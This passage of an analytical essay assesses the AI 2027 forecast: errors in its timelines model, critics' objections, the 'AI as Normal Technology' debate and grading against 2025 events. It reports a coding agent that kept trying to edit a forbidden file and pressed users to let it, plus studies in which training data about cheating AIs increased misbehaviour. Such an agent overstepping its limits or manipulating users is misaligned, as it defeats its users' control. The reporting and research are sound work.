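AI 2027's website explains its early date for the superhuman coder with a graph of METR's measurements and a steeply rising curve. Kokotajlo shared a version of the graph on Twitter, and Alexander shared one on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was pleased that OpenAI's newest models fell on "the faster curve we predicted" rather than the seven-month trend. Titotal reported that Alexander had presented the graph as "AI 2027's prediction".

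Neither simulation had produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. There were several other mistakes:

- The graph left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team told titotal that their horizons were too short to mean anything, but it had kept GPT-3.5, at 8 seconds, while dropping GPT-3, at 2 seconds. The curve fits less well when they are included.
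- It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes, when the correct figure was 15.
- The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%.
- Alexander's version showed 50% time horizons and labelled them as 80%.

Alexander corrected his label when titotal pointed out the mistake. Later versions of the graph included the missing models and moved Claude to the right place. Lifland checked the curve by plotting the simulated runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. He agreed that the public curve didn't represent those runs.

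Months later the team found another bug. The code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The published curve therefore bent less than its caption implied. It was too high in 2025 and about right at the start of 2027.

The team apologised for all this but didn't think it had misled people much. They argued that a typical run of the model would have been lower in 2025 than the published curve, so OpenAI's new models would have looked like even stronger evidence for short timelines. They are right about the direction of the effect, but a measurement far above the model's path would also have meant that the model's prediction had failed, while readers of the public graph saw a success. The team's reply doesn't address Titotal's main complaint, which was that people would judge the model by a curve it hadn't produced.

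A couple of new models also could not show that growth was accelerating. Kokotajlo had said at the time that it was much too early to tell, and the team later agreed that the results were mostly evidence about the speed of doubling. The next big release, GPT-5, was evidence against acceleration. Its 80% horizon was 26 minutes in August 2025, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet five and a half months earlier. That is one doubling every seven months, the slower trend that Alexander thought the models had outpaced.

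### Johnson's findings and the new dates

Johnson had found some of the same faults before titotal did, and his criticisms changed the forecast more. He varied the inputs and found that the result depended mostly on the superexponential curve and the research speed-up, and hardly at all on the current time horizon. With Lifland's inputs, 45% of the runs were superexponential, and these mostly finished early. If all of them finish before a certain date, only one in eleven of the other runs has to do the same for the median to fall before that date. Yet the authors had not given the superexponential assumption much prominence and had said little to justify it.

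He also suspected them of counting the same evidence twice. They had cited the faster progress since 2024 as a reason to think horizons grow superexponentially. But their model also included AIs speeding up research, which could explain the faster progress without any change in the curve. Lifland answered that these were separate effects and that it made sense to model both. They are separate, but if one explains the recent data, the data provide less support for the other. Johnson's third complaint was that progress in the model could run far ahead of the researchers and chips needed to produce it.

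Lifland first defended the model's behaviour, then accepted that it was unreasonable for short starting horizons. The two men talked on a call but still didn't agree about everything, and Lifland rewrote parts of both simulations. He dated the update 7 May 2025, but it reached the website only in June, and he apologised for not announcing it. Lifland and Jurkovic list how each change affected Lifland's median.

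| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth can begin at any horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about how much of progress comes from software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
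| New forecast of researcher numbers | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The separate effects don't add up exactly to the totals, partly because Lifland estimated each from only 5,000 simulated runs.

The biggest change concerned diminishing returns. In the new version, labour and computing power combine into research effort, and each doubling of the total effort so far brings the same amount of progress. If a field has accumulated 100 units of effort, it needs another 100 for the next step and 200 for the one after that. AIs that speed up research still help, but part of their extra effort goes into overcoming the growing difficulty.

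The second change allowed growth to become superexponential partway through a run. Only 25% of runs now began that way, but the chance rose with the time horizon, and eventually about 90% of runs had superexponential growth. Titotal couldn't see why a curve should behave like this. Lifland's reason was that extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten, whereas the case for acceleration at short horizons is weaker. The new version fits his argument better than the original model, in which the type of growth was fixed at the start of each run.

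The update credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of these changes. He and titotal each received a $500 bounty. In June, Lifland wrote that titotal's criticisms didn't significantly change the team's overall median, but he later added that they plausibly would.

By December, the corrections had moved Lifland's median for time-horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had dropped from about 55% to 30%. The May update accounts for 18 months of the 27-month delay, and the other nine come from the bug that titotal's test had exposed in the research speed-up.

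The AI Futures Project called revisions of this size normal. Kokotajlo mentioned another forecaster's estimate, which he thought was badly wrong, that running transformative AI would take at least a hundred million times as much computing power as running GPT-4. He also mentioned an influential earlier model whose median moves from about 2040 to about 2030 when an error is corrected. These examples show that such models are fragile, which gives little reason to rely on one. The better defence is that the original 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039, so even the corrected median was well inside it. Readers who had paid attention to the interval would have been much less surprised by the correction than those who remembered August 2027.

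### More weight on acceleration

The authors later decided that they had given superexponential growth too little weight. They dropped one of their original arguments for it, which was based on an apparent drop in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, from about seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. As titotal had shown, such a drop counts against superexponential growth, because it would mean that the two models were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest, and that progress was slower than it looked. The authors also stopped relying on the recent speed-up, which they agreed was weak evidence, and kept two conceptual arguments.

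The first is that a sufficiently advanced AI would have an infinite time horizon. METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length should be able to do all of them. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AIs are to reach an infinite horizon after a finite amount of progress, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

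The claim that the horizon would be infinite is the weak step. METR requires the AI to succeed at a fixed rate, such as 80%, and an AI that is better than people might still fall short if people nearly always fail at the longest tasks. Lifland imagined human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could make a hundred independent attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the programmers must be able to tell which attempt worked. And if each attempt's chance of success keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below the 1.6% needed to reach 80% overall, and the horizon will be finite. Lifland thought an infinite horizon more likely than not.

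Even if he is right, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until AIs were far more capable than the superhuman coder. The authors accepted this was conceivable but thought such an abrupt change unlikely.

Their second argument expands the original one about skills. Very short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge that differs from task to task, while long projects all require much the same planning and error-correction, so progress on long tasks should come more suddenly. Zvi found this convincing, at least for AIs that have learned the basics.

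Titotal doubted that this applies to AIs, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. He also calculated that, with the median inputs, the curve takes about five weeks to go from 1,000 working years to 10,000. The model counts research done by AIs separately, so these are five weeks of ordinary human research, in which there would be little new data or computing power. It's hard to see what would make an AI so much more reliable in that time. A project of that length might also require a person to spend years learning, and an AI might need retraining to do the same.

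Error rates also pose a difficulty for the argument about skills. If an AI has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it must halve that chance to double its time horizon, whether that horizon is a day or a decade. The argument works only if each halving is easier than the last. That may be true of an AI learning to notice and repair its mistakes, but nobody has measured it.

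Lifland tested the argument against his own intuitions by estimating how difficult the doublings would be at different horizons, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. He expected substantial acceleration to begin only when tasks take weeks or months, and concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. The forecast date depends heavily on when acceleration begins. If growth stays exponential from 15 minutes up to one working week and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI reaches a ten-year horizon in about 60 months, compared with 37 if acceleration begins immediately and 73 if there is none. These figures exclude any research speed-up.

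The case that growth will eventually accelerate is decent, and the authors could reasonably put more than 45% on it. The case for acceleration starting at 15 minutes, which the April model assumed in every superexponential run, is much weaker. The authors' new forecasts also reflected the other corrections, and were later overall despite the extra weight on acceleration.

### Should a flawed model guide decisions?

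Titotal did not mind people making rough models or writing science fiction, but he objected to others basing "life decisions" on them, which he said he had seen happen with AI 2027. As a physicist, he wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone acted on it. He declined to offer his own forecast and recommended plans that would still make sense if AI developed very differently than expected.

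The AI Futures Project answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI is in effect betting that it will take a long time to replace lawyers, while one who avoids any expensive commitment is betting that it might not. He also thought "extreme uncertainty" was too vague to act on. It could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 1% chance for the coming decade, or it could mean giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, which gives a far higher chance.

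Someone who works on AI governance similarly argued that there may be no policy plan that suits both short and long timelines, because what a government can do in the next few years is so different from what it can do over several decades. He found people making personal decisions because of short timelines, such as saving more or putting off a PhD, and these seemed to him sensible, reversible precautions.

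But a model can be worse than no model. One of titotal's supporters mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a well-known paper on government debt that advocates of austerity cited until other researchers found a spreadsheet error. In both cases, numbers made a weak conclusion look strong. AI 2027's curves may have had a similar effect on readers who took them for measurements. In December 2025, AI 2027's authors added a disclaimer to the supplement saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

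The model does seem to have been useful to the forecasters themselves. According to Lifland, it was a significant part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. Because the forecasters had written down their assumptions, Johnson and titotal could also find mistakes that nobody could have found in a hunch.

How much the mistakes mattered to other people depends on what they were deciding. Someone who would change their plans for a one-in-four chance of superhuman coding by the end of 2027 would have changed them at either 55% or 30%, but the April figure of 55% would have misled someone who needed better than even odds into acting.

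Zvi mostly sided with the authors. He agreed with titotal that the model understated its uncertainty, and he expected slower progress than the authors did. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast about people and companies to the standards of physics. He thought a model had to be good enough to use, not just the least bad one available, and that this one was. In his view, the criticisms affected "only the price", meaning the dates and probabilities, and left the basic story of AIs speeding up AI research intact. He still considered 2027 a plausible year for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later.

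That judgement is right about titotal's critique, which never tried to show that AIs couldn't automate research. But it is a little generous to the model, because the model's purpose was to forecast dates.

Zvi also disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who took the episode as proof that warnings about AI need formal peer review. "This is the peer! This is the review!" Zvi wrote. A reader objected that journals review work before publishing it because most people only see the first version. The reader had a point, since few of AI 2027's reviewers had examined the timelines model before the launch. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, while it still showed the original dates.

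## Answering objections to the scenario's premises

Fixing the timelines model changes the predicted date of the superhuman coder, but many of AI 2027's critics would reject the story whatever its date. Some doubt that AIs could speed up their own development much without many more chips. Some expect factories, regulators and cautious institutions to slow everything down. Others think the team should never have published the story, because AIs would read it. Scott Alexander wrote or co-wrote the main replies, first on his own blog and then, in July 2025, on the AI Futures Project's blog.

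### Too few chips

Many sceptics imagine a slow loop in which AIs become slightly more intelligent and automate slightly more of the economy, including the chip factories, and the extra chips make the next AIs slightly more intelligent. Each round has to wait for new factories and for regulators, so they expect the process to take decades.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, his April 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that this loop could run without the factories. He said that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which get more out of the chips companies already have.

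Sceptics reply that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. In their view, a brilliant enough AI might need fewer chips, but it would already have to be smarter than human researchers, so its efficiency can't explain how AIs passed the human level.

Alexander agreed that a shortage of computing power holds research back, but he thought AIs could still provide some speedup. Even if adding researchers wouldn't help, he argued, having the same researchers think faster surely would. The team had also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Each small gain brings the next one sooner, and the team calculated that the resulting takeoff to superintelligence would last about a year.

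"Somewhat faster" is far from superintelligence in a year. AI 2027's takeoff supplement, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives the numbers that connect the two. They guessed that superhuman coders would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold but algorithmic progress only fivefold, because someone would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If coding takes 80% of a project's time, doing it instantly makes the project five times faster. If coding takes half the time, the project goes only twice as fast, and the rest of the fivefold gain has to come from somewhere else, such as using the chips more flexibly.

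The later steps depend on much bigger speed-ups. The supplement starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes that computing power for training stops growing.

| Next milestone | Time humans alone would need (80% interval) | Speed-up when the step begins | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of none | 5 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 | November 2027 |
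| Superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 | April 2028 |

On these figures, 118 years of human research fit into 13 months only because the speed-up keeps multiplying. If a shortage of chips cut every speed-up to a fifth of the estimate, the same research would take more than five years. If the speed-up never rose above fivefold, it would take about 24 years.

The figure of 25 relies mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. None of those surveyed had worked with a superhuman AI researcher, so their answers were informed intuitions. Lunt, who published rival predictions, asked why the second step should take humans 19 years and not a month or a thousand years. Kokotajlo and Lifland did give reasons for some of their estimates, such as how long game-playing AIs took to overcome similar obstacles. But they concede most of Lunt's point by giving an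 interval that runs to a million years.

Alexander's argument counters the claim that a fixed stock of chips allows no speed-up at all. It doesn't show that the speed-up would grow large enough to produce a one-year takeoff, and by June 2026 he was openly unsure that it would. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he called self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking and said it might "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or "go vertical". He preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because Kokotajlo's seemed to need a multi-step argument about computing power "that I can't entirely wrap my head around".

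He now gave a 25% chance that less than a year would separate AIs able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AIs smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median estimate for the gap was four years. He denied having changed his mind since AI 2027, pointing out that he had said at the time that the scenario's pace had only about a 20% chance. But in his April 2025 post he explained the argument about computing power without expressing this doubt, and called himself sceptical only of the step about factories.

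### Factories and regulators

If the argument about chips is right, OpenBrain has a datacentre full of superintelligences in a world that otherwise hasn't changed, and it still needs factories to build anything. Alexander thought this order of events mattered. In the sceptics' loop, AIs that are 30% smarter try to automate a world that slightly weaker AIs have already improved. In AI 2027, the AIs become superintelligent before they turn to the economy, so they should get through the obstacles much faster. His answer about factories therefore depends on his answer about chips, because if AIs need new chip factories to reach superintelligence, progress follows the sceptics' slower loop instead.

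His model was Willow Run, the wartime bomber plant that Ford got running in three years. He attributed its speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He expected superintelligences to have all of these, since they would supply the talent themselves and investors would compete to provide the money. In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy Ford if it wanted factories.

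He thought governments would help because they would fall behind their rivals if they didn't. If full automation made an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, a country that hesitated would have about half the economy of an initially equal rival after four years. He also thought the AIs would be good at persuading politicians.

The Willow Run comparison favors the scenario, because Ford was mass-producing a bomber that another company had already designed, while the AIs would have to invent much of what they made. Even so, it supports a conversion in three years. The scenario allows one year, on the grounds that superintelligences should outperform the bureaucrats of the 1940s. Alexander said he doubted the step from three years to one.

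In June 2026 he estimated how long it would take, once an AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, for AIs to actually be doing half of them. His median was ten years, because personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after they became useful for them, and AI had so far spread faster. He gave only a 25% chance that it would take less than three years. An AI might shorten the delay by acting as its own IT department, connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. He called regulation "a very strong argument" for a longer delay, though he noted that it had set back even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

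In AI 2027, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, and people are losing their jobs to Agent-5 the following year. That is unusually fast by Alexander's later estimates. He had accepted much of the objection, but it did little to reassure him because his median estimate for AIs to overtake human geniuses was four years. In most of the futures he imagined, superhuman AI arrives while companies are still getting used to ordinary AI.

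### "Normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, built an account of AI around delays like these. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute happened to publish two weeks after AI 2027, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They call it normal in the sense that it changes the world only when people put it to use, and that this takes decades because organisations adapt slowly and are careful where mistakes have serious consequences. Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in this sense, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

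In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is slow to be deployed. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Because the delay is in deployment, they thought their argument would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast.

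Alexander replied in July 2025 with AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thought *AI as Normal Technology* had focused on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can open a chatbot between patients, even if the hospital needs years of meetings to install a prediction tool. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which seemed right to him as a psychiatrist. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. As evidence that many users weren't cautious, he noted that millions of people kept asking the chatbot Grok questions after an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler".

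Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander's post "mostly talks past us". A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but those people still have to learn what to do with it. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

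They had the stronger argument about statistics, because the number of people using AI reveals little about how much their work has changed. But Alexander had another, better argument, which didn't depend on doctors or lawyers adopting AI. The scenario only needs AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt it quickly. AI companies are expert users of their own products and face little regulation, so they could automate their research even if hospitals changed nothing. The military was moving quickly too. The US Defense Department had just signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies, a step AI 2027 hadn't expected until late 2026.

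Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think self-improving AIs would become superintelligent, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them. So their essay had barely discussed self-improvement, which Alexander considered the main disagreement. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AIs did achieve self-improvement, the central event of AI 2027.

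The two sides also disagreed about how far AI could surpass humans. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought the remaining error in such tasks comes mostly from chance. Alexander saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. He argued that the fastest sprinter alive is an outlier in a large population but nowhere near the speed of light, and that the most charming politician is probably no closer to the limit of charm.

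They replied that they had never said human biology sets the limit, since people's abilities include their tools and improve along with them. One reader of Alexander's post objected that each new champion tends to beat the last by a smaller margin. Alexander's argument makes it likely that there is some room above the best humans, but it doesn't show that there is a lot.

Alexander's argument about learning was stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that safety limits how fast AIs can learn from the real world, which is why self-driving cars took two decades. Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it must be possible to learn from much less experience. The same reader suspected that evolution had given the teenagers a head start. That may explain why driving is harder for machines to learn, but it clearly doesn't have to take them two decades.

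On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to rely on monitoring, audits and other controls that work whatever an AI's values are. Alexander agreed that these would help with early AIs, and the slowdown ending depends on them. He compared using them against a superintelligence to choosing a good password when a foreign intelligence service wants you dead, and thought it wiser to avoid having such an enemy. Anyone who expects AIs to stay near human level can reasonably prefer controls, so this disagreement depends on how capable AIs will become.

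Narayanan and Kapoor also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that it was zero all along, and they thought the published odds had too little basis to guide policy. They contrasted it with nuclear war, but Alexander answered that skilled forecasters had also disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. He also recalled early March 2020, when predictions of a global Covid pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions and some people concluded that they didn't need to prepare. Covid is a convenient example because the warning came true, but he was right that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it.

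### Looking for a disagreement

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for something in the near future that they strongly disagreed about, and failed to find it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who was there, then drafted a joint essay, which Asterisk published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed it with Narayanan and Kapoor, but Alexander was not an author.

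They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AIs that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, nothing about it would be normal. They all thought AIs might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if AIs still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, opposed giving current AIs control of critical systems, and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

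They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team did so "only barely". Since publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

Some of this agreement comes from the definition, because people can easily accept that AI will be normal until it can do nearly everything. They would find it harder to agree on what happens just before then. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't believe a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they thought it would need long experience of the real world. They also expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. If both camps expect much the same events until 2029, nobody can tell from those events which camp is right.

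A year later the disagreement was easier to test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL and sorted opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They put themselves high on both. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics take the power seriously but ignore the obstacles. They also faulted people who point to an obstacle and stop there. If slow clinical trials would hold up AI's new drugs, the three want to know how to make trials faster.

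They still expected people and organisations to set the pace of change, but also expected AI to keep improving quickly. Self-improvement, which they had barely mentioned in 2025, was now the first item on their research agenda. They saw a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

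This is a good test of AI 2027, whose scenario depends on AIs progressing from writing code to directing research. Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the difficulty, and their takeoff supplement gives a 30% chance that this step requires a scientific breakthrough, perhaps because a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a research result matters. They guessed that humans alone would need 2 to 15 years for it, and that AI help would shorten this a great deal. The rejected papers are evidence that the step is real, but they don't show how long it will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

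### Could the story make AIs worse?

AIs learn to write by predicting text, and a lot of the text about superintelligence describes it killing everyone. Some critics feared that an AI might take this as a description of how it should behave. If so, AI 2027 could help cause the disaster it warns about.

Alexander, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland replied in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Its developers then reward it for helpful and honest answers, and for solving problems such as coding tasks. The team thought this later training mattered much more. Claude's pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction, but Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be.

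They were more worried about the problem-solving. At the software company Replit, a coding agent told not to edit a file kept trying to edit it, and eventually tried to talk its users into doing so. The agent didn't need to learn this from a story, because training had rewarded it for getting things done. In the scenario, Agent-4 acquires its goals in much the same way.

The clearest evidence against the team came from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained Claude on fake documents that described it constantly cheating at its tasks, and it then cheated more often than a version trained on documents that described it as honest. The team replied that the researchers had added the documents by fine-tuning, which affects a model more strongly than the same text would in the middle of pretraining. They also noted that further training in good behaviour removed nearly all of the effect, although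 a slight increase remained in one condition, which the experimenters didn't explain.

The team also had practical reasons for not worrying that the scenario would make AIs behave badly. It would add little to the many stories about bad AIs that already exist, and a company worried about such stories can leave them out of its training data. If a superintelligence's values depended on details this small, they thought, people would already have failed. And if stories do influence AIs, ones about good AIs should make them better. Alexander later gave $5,000 to someone who planned to produce about five thousand novels in which AI goes well.

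Tice, Radmard and colleagues then tested pretraining directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which they call the first controlled study of the question. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text containing different amounts of discussion of well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. They report that adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AIs notably increased misaligned behaviour, and that adding documents about aligned AIs reduced it.

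These results undercut the team's first answer to the Anthropic experiment, because here the documents had an effect without any fine-tuning. They support the idea behind the five thousand novels. They don't show that AI 2027 caused harm, since the experimenters deliberately raised the share of such documents, which a single website can't do. The team's main claim, that later training outweighs pretraining, depends on how much of the effect survives that training in the most capable models. The team had recommended work on the problem by Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical".

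A reader of the team's post suggested that the danger might remain in situations that later training never covered, where an AI might fall back on characters it had read about. The reader thought chatbots that encourage people's delusions behave rather like Iago. A superintelligence would constantly face situations that nobody had trained it for, so the suggestion deserved a fuller answer than the team gave.

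They also did not discuss what an AI might learn from the story without imitating its characters. Max Harms had already pointed out that a real Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 and would know that a committee might try to shut it down.

### Rival forecasts

The AI 2027 team regularly told people who found its story implausible to write a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor declined. When the team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they said that this kind of forecasting makes sense only to people who already share AI 2027's worldview. They think human choices could lead to radically different futures, so they won't pick one. This fits their position, but it also means that nobody can check their forecast month by month for mistakes, as critics have done with AI 2027.

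Others took up the invitation. Titotal, the physicist who later wrote a detailed critique of the timelines model, wrote *Slopworld*, about a future in which the danger comes from mediocre AI. Taylor Lunt published a list of predictions for the end of 2027. Lunt expects that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most programmers by then, and that it will still reason in written words rather than neuralese. Lunt also predicts that no Chinese spies will have stolen a model's weights, that no committee with the power to pause AI will have debated doing so, and that the market for AI companions will at least double, driven as much by loneliness as by better AI.

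Lunt's main reason was that language models would plateau because they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking that makes unexpected connections and produces good jokes and scientific ideas. Lunt blamed their design, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) to produce each word or piece of a word. Lunt compared this to solving a hard problem while having to write down one word every ten seconds and then forget everything else.

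The comparison is too harsh. These models keep much of their internal working for earlier words and can use it to produce the next one. But they can feed their latest conclusions back into the earlier layers only by writing them down, a limitation that neuralese removes in AI 2027. Lunt acknowledged that the predictions were guesses based on using these models for real programming. The predictions also depend heavily on the plateau, and in November 2026 even Kapoor and colleagues, who doubted that AI agents could yet do open-ended research, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

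## Grading the scenario against events

Lunt's predictions don't come due until the end of 2027, but AI 2027 also gives dates and figures for 2025 and 2026, which readers can already check. The AI 2027 team measures pace instead of just marking each claim true or false, because a story that puts an event in June when it happens in October has the right event but the wrong speed. They list the claims they can check, work out how far reality had come by a given date, and compare that with how far the story had come. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

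*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) applied this method to all the story's predictions through the end of 2025. It concluded that measurable quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive claims were on schedule.

### From a prediction to a pace

When AI 2027 came out, the best AI solved 72% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming tasks. The story had the best score reaching 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the simplest calculation, the pace is the progress that happened divided by the progress in the story:

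pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

So this benchmark moved at about a fifth of the predicted speed.

A grader can also divide the time a change takes in the story by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, or at about 33% of the predicted pace. Lifland later put the team's own figure for valuation at 44%, so small choices about dates and formulas can move a grade by about ten percentage points.

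In AI 2027, the leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's actual figure was about $20 billion.

### Averaging the grades

The 65% combines 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. They didn't want computing power to make up almost half of the grade, because they were much less sure what AIs would be able to do with a given amount of it. Their reason is sensible, and their method makes the forecast look worse than equal weighting does.

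Computing power was mostly on schedule. The largest single training run may have been behind, because the graders guessed that no company had run one substantially larger than that for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the story's date. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve in the team's public graph. Most readers had seen the graph but not the simulated runs, so a strict examiner would use the lower figure.

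The descriptive claims are harder to grade, but several look accurate. AI 2027 described companies in mid-2025 advertising AI agents as personal assistants but struggling to get people to use them. That July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people adopted it. The scenario also described specialised coding agents starting to change programming, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year.

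The scenario clearly overstated the gap between companies. It puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, which is closer to Steven Veld's later scenario than to their own. They also wondered whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode refuted their claim that AIs would no longer misbehave as wildly as they had in 2023 and 2024, though it was unclear how far users had provoked it.

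Other predictions that passed were easier to get right. The authors themselves pointed out that AI companies were already training models on written specifications when the story came out. They marked bioweapon abilities as on schedule because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Another reader asked how claims about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when the team's graph gave Agent-1 a time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any AI then available. "Great at helping with AI research" can describe a model that saves programmers an afternoon or one that does a month's work by itself, and only the second would keep the scenario on schedule.

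### Stretching the calendar

In the story, AIs go from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the story's pace, this takeoff would start about 32 months after publication and end about 51 months after, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't adopt these dates because they expected the 2025 pace to slow as the supply of computing power and human researchers grew more slowly in later years. They set up their newer forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates without this slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out any help from AIs in designing chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

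A more basic problem with stretching the calendar is that it assumes every part of the scenario will run late by the same proportion. The events of 2027 happen quickly in the scenario because AIs are speeding up research. Later events will slip by more than the early ones did if AIs speed up research less than the scenario assumes, but reality could catch up if they speed it up more. A pace measured in 2025, when AIs were contributing little, is hardly any evidence of which will happen.

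### The 17% figure

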